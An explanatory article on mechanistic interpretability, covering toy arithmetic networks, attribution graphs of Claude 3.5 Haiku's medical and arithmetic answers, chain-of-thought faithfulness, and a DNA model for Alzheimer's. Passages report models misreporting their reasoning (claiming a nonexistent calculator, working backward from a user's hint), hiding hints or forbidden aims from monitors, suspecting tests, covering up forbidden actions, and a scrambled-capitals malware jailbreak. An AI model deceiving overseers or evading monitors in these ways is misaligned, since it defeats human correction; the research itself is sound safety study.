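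The researchers then trained many networks with attention strengths in between. Strong attention usually led to the Clock and weak attention to the Pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved as the networks got wider. Some networks may use both at once. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The circular algorithms are the best understood, but not necessarily the most common.

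This doesn't refute Nanda and colleagues, whose network had ordinary attention, but it means that a reconstruction of one network can't be assumed to hold for another that does the same task with the same perfect score. How different the two algorithms are also depends on how abstractly one describes them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) mentions a 2025 paper that describes all the known addition algorithms in a single framework, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

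### Two accounts of the same networks

Zhong and colleagues found different algorithms in different networks. A more awkward disagreement arose over networks with the same design, trained on the same task. The networks received two rearrangements of five cards in a row and had to name the single rearrangement equivalent to doing one after the other. There are 120 possible rearrangements, and combining any two always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group. Addition modulo 113 is also a group, so researchers hoped to find a relative of the clock algorithm.

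Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found an algorithm for combining rearrangements that includes the clock algorithm as a special case. Any rearrangement can be written as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined rearrangement. Rotations can be written this way too. On their account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and compares the product with every candidate answer. The scores this predicts for two of the possible kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores. Removing the product for the more important kind raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

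Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case with single numbers. Instead, the neurons seemed to sort rearrangements into sets called cosets. One coset might contain every rearrangement that puts card 1 in fifth place. A neuron for that coset is inactive whenever the combined rearrangement belongs to it, so if the neuron is active, card 1 is not in fifth place. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pairing of card and place, are enough to identify the result.

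Stander and colleagues backed their account with interventions on 128 networks. According to the account, a neuron outputs zero because its two inputs cancel out, so reversing the sign of one input should destroy the network's accuracy, and reversing both should have no effect. Accuracy fell to zero in the first case and stayed at 100 per cent in the second. The account also implies that the network would work better if its neurons output the absolute value of their sum instead of cutting off at zero. With that change, the loss fell by a factor of several million. Stander and colleagues argue that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits this account equally well.

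Both teams had examined weights, fitted formulas and run ablations, and both accounts had passed these checks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both accounts were right about individual neurons but incomplete about how neurons work together. They noticed that each neuron's weights come from a small set of points that each rearrangement swaps with one another. For rearrangements of four cards, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron. They proved that a neuron has this structure exactly when it has both of the properties the earlier teams had described. Their account adds which points each neuron uses and how the neurons' outputs sum to the right answer.

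Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account was wrong, and the results again seemed to support that account. Interventions can rule out an explanation if its predictions fail, but when the predictions succeed, several rival explanations may have predicted the same results.

### Explanations as proofs

Wu and colleagues therefore wanted a test that a vague or incomplete account would fail. They took it from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which turns an explanation into a proof that the network is right at least a certain percentage of the time. Anyone can prove this without understanding the network by running every input, so an explanation is useful if it makes a shorter proof possible. The proof relies on the explanation for the parts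 of the network it covers and assumes the worst about everything else, so an explanation that leaves out something important gives a weak guarantee.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, and the network copies the number with the most weight.

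| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on the size of a number | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a rougher description of attention | About 2 million | 31.6% |

The shorter proofs rely more on understanding the network, but they guarantee less because the explanation is only approximately true and the proof has to allow for every difference between it and the network. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was generally tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. The tightness of the guarantee therefore measures how faithful the explanation is, whether or not a reader finds it convincing.

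Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five cards. Their explanation implies that the network treats all pairs of inputs in essentially the same way. A proof can therefore check one pair on an idealised version of the network, then bound how far the real network can differ from it. This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running the network on every pair. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and gave no guarantee for roughly half. The coset account gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100.

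All 100 networks fitted both of the earlier descriptions, but in many of those without a guarantee, Wu and colleagues found specific departures from their account, such as missing neurons. They conclude that they understand about half of the networks, a more definite limit than most claims in this field have.

A weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, though, because a good explanation can be translated clumsily into a proof. Gross and colleagues also found that small unexplained errors build up. When they simplified each grid of weights separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the guarantee vanished, even though the actual error was small. This will be harder to avoid in networks with many layers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity, but the method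 also needs a precise statement of what counts as a right answer. A short program can define right answers for sums and card rearrangements, but nobody can write a precise definition for chest X-rays.

### How many explanations can pass

The dispute over the card networks ended with one account that included the other two. Researchers then asked whether the usual tests would single out one explanation. The strictest of these tests come from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory and presents it as a guard against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with what happens inside the model.

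Suppose a network adds three numbers on a 12-hour clock, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third. If the researcher is right, the inputs 7, 8 and 1 should give a partial sum of 3 and an answer of 4, and the inputs 2, 3 and 6 should give a partial sum of 5. The researcher finds the activity thought to hold the partial sum, copies it from the second run into the first, and expects the answer to change from 4 to 6, which is 5 + 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. At 100 per cent, the network responds to every swap as the algorithm does.

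Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that can compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit could be read as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement each. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 places altogether, and every one scored 100 per cent on the swaps.

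As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four combinations of inputs and, as with the two-factor model M earlier, more than one rule fits all four. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions. Harder tasks may therefore have fewer competing explanations, but the evidence for this is limited. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

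Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a deeper problem with the swaps. To test an algorithm, a researcher needs a map that shows which internal activity corresponds to which step. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which can do little more than rotate and rescale the activity, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched perfectly with any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof needs only mild conditions, such as that different inputs produce different internal activity.

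They confirmed this on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The task was to work out which person in a sentence receives something. With a flexible enough map, the swaps came out right 100 per cent of the time, so the map itself was evidently producing the correct results. Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but it could also hide a real mechanism, because some networks seem to store information in ways that a linear map would miss. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map needed may itself be evidence of what a model has learned.

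### What to ask of an explanation instead

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions, without feeling obliged to reject either. There had already been a similar argument over a method that searches for linear maps. Critics showed that swapping activity could switch on pathways that are normally dormant, so that the explanation misdescribed the mechanism. The method's defenders replied that the explanations still let people predict and control the network's behaviour.

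That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to change what a network does on familiar inputs, but it is less reassuring for a doctor or anyone else who needs to know when a model will fail. The Clock and the Pizza give the same answers until someone removes some of the circles, and then only the Pizza makes mistakes.

Nor did preferring the simplest explanation narrow the candidates to one in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. They suggest requiring researchers to account for everything an explanation leaves out and to check the explanation against several independent criteria. The evidence for the clock algorithm partly meets this standard, since it covers the embeddings, the neurons, the final weights and the effects of ablation. But Chughtai and colleagues had a similar range of evidence for their matrices.

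*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) distinguishes between showing that a small circuit is sufficient for a behaviour and showing that no smaller circuit is. A researcher can show sufficiency by finding one such circuit, and the work involved does not depend on how many others exist. Showing that no smaller circuit is sufficient means ruling out every one, which takes as much work as testing them all. Many published explanations rest on evidence of sufficiency alone.

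Small decisions by the researcher also affect the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that equally defensible ways of analysing a network lead to different circuits, which are not functionally interchangeable. It also cites a survey by Miller and colleagues, who found that faithfulness scores based on ablation can change greatly with seemingly insignificant choices, such as the ablation method. A regulator given one of these circuits as evidence would need to know what the others looked like.

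### From sums to language models

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took much manual effort and that their measurements suited only one task. Other researchers have since extended the analysis to new kinds of arithmetic. *The Discrete-Log Clock* applies it to multiplication modulo a number, where earlier researchers had found every frequency in use and no clear pattern. A discrete logarithm turns multiplication into addition, as an ordinary logarithm does, so a clock can still work if the numbers are arranged around it in a different order.

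Language models are far larger, and researchers need other tools to study them, such as sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features. Even so, researchers have been able to read parts of their arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. They found that the model uses the same base-10 addition mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and times, such as which month comes six months after August. One might expect it to use a 12-hour clock like the one above for months, a 7-hour clock for weekdays and a 24-hour clock for times.

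This is a good reason to expect the model to answer untried date questions correctly, because the same mechanism has already handled many other kinds of addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* notes that the expectation holds only as long as the model keeps using that mechanism and the mechanism keeps controlling the answer. Nanda and colleagues could remove everything else from the small adding network and show that it still added correctly. A model that also writes letters and answers medical questions has many more parts to remove, and many more of them could produce an answer in another way.

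## A language model answering a medical question: partial reconstruction and stated reasoning

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company released in October 2024, arrived at individual answers, without trying to explain the whole model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these traces, including one about a pregnant patient.

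### A diagnosis the model had not written

The prompt describes a 32-year-old patient who is 30 weeks pregnant and has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and blood tests show slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its most likely answers included visual disturbances, which ranked first, and protein in the urine.

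Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that raises blood pressure. The prompt does not contain the word, and the model had not written it when it gave its answer, but Lindsey and colleagues found that features for preeclampsia were active inside the model. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something recognisable. The researchers identified these by looking at other texts that activated them. Some responded most strongly to the word "preeclampsia", some to symptoms of the condition, and some to any discussion of it.

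In the trace, the patient's details activated the preeclampsia features, with pregnancy contributing most and blood pressure second. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis, and these made the two answers more likely. The patient's details also activated features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can cause pain in that part of the abdomen.

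To test the trace, the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features and ran the prompt again. The features for the confirming symptoms switched off, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of the other diagnosis in the trace, a gallbladder or bile duct disorder. The first answer therefore depended on a diagnosis that appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

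A doctor can judge these steps. For example, it makes sense for pregnancy to count most, because preeclampsia occurs only during pregnancy or soon after. But this was a single textbook case, and Lindsey and colleagues warn against relying on such tools to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

Another of their cases was harder to reconstruct. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, mild breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model's answer was to ask about chest pain. Features for heart failure were active because of his swollen ankles and breathlessness. Features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, were also active, but hardly any of his symptoms contributed to them. Asking about chest pain is a good way to tell the two conditions apart, but the researchers could not determine whether the model had compared them or had simply learned to ask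 about chest pain because a heart attack can kill quickly.

### How to draw an attribution graph

These traces come from attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make them.

Like the adding network, a language model has attention steps and neurons, but it alternates between them many times. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several apparently unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the output of the neuron layers. Its units are called features, and the version for Haiku has 30 million of them. Training also penalised the network for using many features at once, so only about 235 were active on average for each word or word fragment.

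This replacement network is easier to read than the original but makes mistakes. For each prompt, the researchers calculate how its results differ from the original's and add the difference back as "error nodes", which affect the computation but can't be interpreted. They also copy the original's attention steps and hold them fixed. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

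Holding attention fixed makes the links between features simple to calculate. If a source feature s has activity a, and the connection from it to a target feature t has weight w, then

influence of s on t = a × w

The target adds up everything it receives. If the total exceeds its threshold, it passes on the total, and otherwise it passes on nothing. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this could work for a preeclampsia feature with a threshold of 2.5.

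| Source | Activity | Weight | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| High blood pressure | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Error nodes | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

Removing the liver result leaves 3.6, which is still above the threshold. Removing the pregnancy leaves 2.0, and the feature switches off.

The full graph describes an imperfect copy of the model and can have millions of links even for a short prompt. A pruning program keeps the parts that most influence the output, directly or through other features. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the researchers group related features by hand under labels such as "preeclampsia" to produce the simplified diagram that readers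 see.

Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by intervening on that model. They label and group the features before measuring the results. In their clearest example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a step for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento. The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin, so the model did not use only the two-step route.

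These tests have weaknesses. The way researchers intervene guarantees that some internal effects match the graph, so the effect on the model's output is better evidence. The interventions are also crude, because they usually change a whole group of features at once, often by much more than the model itself would. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the intervention and much worse many layers later. A successful intervention may also fit a rival explanation equally well, as the experiments on card rearrangements showed.

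### What the graphs leave out

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they estimate that even in these cases the method captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Part of the gap is the replacement network's error, which for Haiku was 21.7 per cent of the neuron layers' output on a normalised scale. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a replacement that runs without corrections drifts from the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 18-layer model and found that its best replacement chose the same next word as the original only half the time, on prompts that excluded the easiest cases. Occasionally the error nodes hide everything of interest. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the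 nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not determine how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

The graphs also take the attention steps as given, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended and offered three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Medical exams commonly use multiple-choice questions, and a graph of a model's answer to one could have the same gap.

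A doctor may also want to know why a model did not consider a particular diagnosis. The graphs help little with this because by default they include only active features. The researchers can add an inactive feature, but they first have to guess which of the 30 million to choose.

Even the feature labels can be wrong. For arithmetic, the researchers could check what a feature responded to by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled many features when relying on example texts alone. The labels of preeclampsia features can't be checked this way because there is no complete list of inputs to run.

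### One prompt at a time

Pregnancy contributed half of the total in the invented table, but a doctor cannot treat this as a general rule. For a pregnant woman with normal blood pressure and a normal liver, pregnancy would contribute 2.0, which is below the threshold, so the feature might stay off. A reader could make the same mistake with a list of Shapley values for model M, where two factors do harm only together. An attribution graph is more informative than such a list because it shows intermediate steps, and with the weights and the threshold one could calculate the total for the second woman. However, the error of 0.4 and the attention steps are specific to the first patient's prompt, and the weights between features at different words depend on those attention steps. Researchers therefore have to draw a new graph for each new patient.

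Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected replacement to an approximation of a curve near one point, which is exact at that point and gets worse further away. They also tried to interpret the connections between features that do not depend on the prompt. Most of these connections made sense for addition, but elsewhere they found them hard to understand, partly because the features are often too specific. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", expecting to find a feature for producing that word, but no feature was active for all twelve.

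Some features recur across tasks, which suggests a general mechanism. One responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in sums, in a table of astronomical measurements and in academic references, where the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. Such evidence comes closer to a reconstruction than any single graph does. For diagnosis, researchers would need to show that the same preeclampsia features guide the model's answers for many patients, including some with ambiguous symptoms.

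Drawing graphs for many patients would be slow. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can often see the main mechanism within ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two, before any tests. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, reports that several laboratories, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have replicated and extended the method.

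### How Haiku adds, and how it claims to add

Reading a graph takes expertise, but anyone can ask a language model how it got its answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

The attribution graph shows a different method. One pathway estimates the size of the answer, using features that respond to adding something near 36 to something near 60 and lead to a feature for sums near 92. A second pathway works out only the last digit, using a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The graph contains no carried 1. Asking the question in the form that led to the schoolbook explanation produced the same addition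 features.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted the weights until the sums came out right, whatever method that required. The explanations imitate training text in which people describe carrying the 1. The written account is a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it is not how this model adds, so checking it gives no information about which sums the model will get wrong.

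After its answer about the pregnant patient, the model added that her symptoms strongly suggested preeclampsia. This explanation agreed with the graph on the main point, but without the graph a doctor could not have known that it was more faithful than the one the model gave for the sum.

### Reasoning written before the answer

In both of those examples, the model wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. Many newer models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. A language model produces text one piece at a time and takes everything it has already written as input for the next piece. A written step can therefore be part of the inference pathway, if the model uses it.

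Lindsey and colleagues compared cases where Haiku's written reasoning did and did not match how it reached its answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model working from the square root of 64, as it had written. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot compute directly. In one version, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

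In a second version, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model needed to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. It divided 4 by 5, gave the result of 0.8 as the cosine, and then presented the multiplication as if it led to 4. Suppressing the features for the hint or for the division made 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the hint, the model changed its steps to reach the new answer. When they added hints to the square root problem, it still correctly gave 8 as the square root of 64. The graph did not show why the model used the hint, since this depended on attention.

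*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment that tested how often models mention the hints they use. It examined two models that reason at length before answering, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, or an answer hidden in data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had probably used the hint, so the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned it. They also corrected for answers that change by chance.

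Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Both models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two sets of questions. Training Claude to solve difficult reasoning problems increased how often it mentioned hints at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set and 20 per cent on the other.

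These figures show that written reasoning can omit something that decided the answer, but not that the rest of the reasoning is false. A hint is unusually easy to use without mentioning it, because copying an answer takes no working out. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps. On these tasks, the reasoning usually revealed a forbidden aim, and the model needed considerable help to hide it, such as detailed instructions from a person. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer.

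A problem that forced one model to write out its reasoning may not force its successor to do so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

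Patients and clinicians increasingly consult closed models such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and can see only what those models write. The hint test suits these models because it needs only prompts and answers. For the pregnant patient, a tester could add that a colleague suspects gallstones, then check whether the question the model suggests changes and whether its explanation mentions the colleague. Considering a colleague's view is reasonable, unlike copying an answer from hidden data, but a doctor who wants a second opinion needs to know whether the model reached its own conclusion or repeated the colleague's.

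### Whether to keep trying for a complete account

Some of the field's main researchers have changed their aims because even one answer is so hard to explain. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how early optimism about features faded in 2024 and 2025. Teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no connection to religion. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

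Neel Nanda, who led the reconstruction of the adding network, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe and judging methods by their measurable results on tasks. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. During safety tests, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. To see how it would behave without that suspicion, Anthropic's researchers suppressed it with steering, a simple technique that adds or subtracts a pattern of activity in the model. They did not need to understand the model's mechanisms in detail to do this.

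Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarises him as warning that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead". Nanda sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Anthropic's team, which had developed the attribution graphs, described a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but that a complete account has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives the decline of written reasoning as one reason. Another is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why.

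Both teams still study the insides of models, but they no longer treat a complete explanation as necessary for success. This suits their purposes, because a partial explanation may be enough to answer a single question, such as whether a model behaved badly because it suspected it was being tested. A doctor who wants to know under what conditions a model's diagnoses fail has a harder problem, because the failure may lie in the part that nobody explained.

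Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that companies keep AI out of many high-stakes uses because they cannot set limits on the errors it might make, and that better interpretability could help set them. He also points out that models can predict DNA and protein sequences without giving biologists any insight into them. A partial account of how such a model works could reveal some of what it has learned, but setting a limit on all its possible errors requires some knowledge of everything that could affect its output.

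A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to the demand for early results, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had the theories. But Newton and Darwin both succeeded, so their examples are little evidence of how often this kind of open-ended research succeeds.

### Making networks easier to read, or reading them as they are

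OpenAI researchers have tried to make a complete account easier to reach by training small language models with almost all their weights forced to zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). They then gave the models simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string in computer code, and looked for the smallest part of the network that could do each task.

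In the quotation task, one neuron detects that a quotation has opened and another registers whether it opened with a single or a double mark. An attention step then copies this information to the end of the quotation, where the model needs it. A reader can follow the whole path, and it still works when the rest of the network is deleted, which is the usual test. The parts needed for such tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse networks than in ordinary networks of the same accuracy. But sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary ones of equal ability, so for now they are better suited to studying mechanisms than to answering patients' questions, and the networks people use would still need their own explanations.

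Other researchers doubt that ordinary networks are as hard to interpret as they look. Attribution graphs rely on a replacement network because single neurons seemed uninterpretable, and much of what the graphs miss comes from the replacement's errors. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with its own neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Their method traces circuits directly from neurons, without training a replacement network.

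In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire disputes an idea he had helped to popularise, that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. The best-known example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now argues that the neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines, which both have. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. As IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports, he estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

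The improvement is smaller than it might seem. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* puts his new estimate for a sample of 500 neurons in that model at about 70 per cent. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not compare like with like. Nanda thinks the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. He also doubts that understanding neurons individually would ever guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects might do something different in combination with another neuron.

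In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons for each word in one Qwen model, about 7.8 per cent of those in the parts of the network the model was using. Its prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But larger models have many more neurons, so the largest Gemma 3 still needed about twenty times as many per word as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a person following one prediction would have more labels to read in a larger model.

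### Translating a model's activity into text

Both Anthropic's team and its critics are increasingly interested in tools that describe a model's internal activity at a given moment in ordinary sentences, rather than as lists of neurons and features. One kind, the natural language autoencoder, has two networks. The first writes a description of the activity, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. If the rebuilt activity is close to the original, the description must have captured much of the information in it.

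Lindsey reports that this approach is proving more tractable than complete explanation, and that Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models in use. The team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

The essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a user cannot tell which part of the activity led to which part of the description, and that the network that writes the description can invent the thoughts the monitor is supposed to detect. A good reconstruction does not rule out such inventions, because the second network may reconstruct the activity from a few accurate words in the description and ignore a false sentence next to them.

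Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier tools of this kind in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* They found that the describing network could do well on the standard tests without access to the activity it was meant to describe. In more controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information stored in the describing network rather than in the model being described.

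This mistake is especially easy to make in medicine. Suppose a tool interprets Haiku's activity as Haiku processes the pregnant patient's case, and reports that the model suspects preeclampsia. That activity represents her pregnancy, blood pressure and liver results. A tool trained on medical textbooks could infer preeclampsia from these even if Haiku had not. One way to check is to suppress Haiku's preeclampsia features and leave the symptom features unchanged. If the tool still reports preeclampsia, it probably inferred the diagnosis itself.

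## Pleiades: turning a model's internal signals into a hypothesis about Alzheimer's disease

Lindsey and colleagues could recognise the preeclampsia features in Haiku because doctors already knew the condition. Some biologists hope to learn something new from a model's internal activity. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for interpreting neural networks, tried this with Pleiades, a model of human DNA, and arrived at the hypothesis that the lengths of DNA fragments in a person's blood can help detect Alzheimer's disease.

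### A model of DNA and its chemical marks

Prima Mente, an AI biology company, developed Pleiades. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes three sizes of the model, the largest with 7 billion weights. The company trained it on human DNA together with its methylation, the pattern of small chemical tags that cells attach to the DNA letter C. Methylation affects which genes are active without changing the sequence of letters, and its pattern differs between cell types, such as neurons and white blood cells. The training data contained 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing one letter or one tag. Like a language model, Pleiades first learned to predict the next token.

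Dying cells release short fragments of their DNA into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools to form nucleosomes. About 147 letters wrap around each spool, and the stretch linking it to the next brings the total to about 167. Enzymes tend to cut the DNA between spools, so many fragments are about 167 letters long. A fragment's length therefore carries some information about how the cell packed its DNA and how it died.

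Prima Mente used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study to train a classifier for Alzheimer's disease. About half had a clinical diagnosis, and the two groups were well matched for age and sex. The samples yielded more than 30 billion DNA fragments, and the researchers kept those from parts of the genome where methylation differs between the cell types relevant to the disease. Pleiades turned each fragment into an embedding, a list of numbers taken from the model's last layer. A second network combined the embeddings of the fragments from each region, then combined the regions into a single embedding for each person and estimated whether that person had Alzheimer's.

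Reports of how well this works differ. The newsletter Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146* gives an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting Alzheimer's from blood DNA. NVIDIA's *Prima Mente Decodes Brain Signals With AI Foundation Models*, a page promoting the hardware that Prima Mente used, gives a score of 0.89 for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 0.97 with protein tests added. The trade magazine GEN reported the 0.89 as "an 89% success rate". If the 0.89 is an AUROC, that is a mistake, because an AUROC is not the share of people who would be diagnosed correctly.

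### What the embeddings contain

These figures don't show which properties of the blood DNA the classifier used. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published with Prima Mente in January 2026, describes how the two companies tried to find out.

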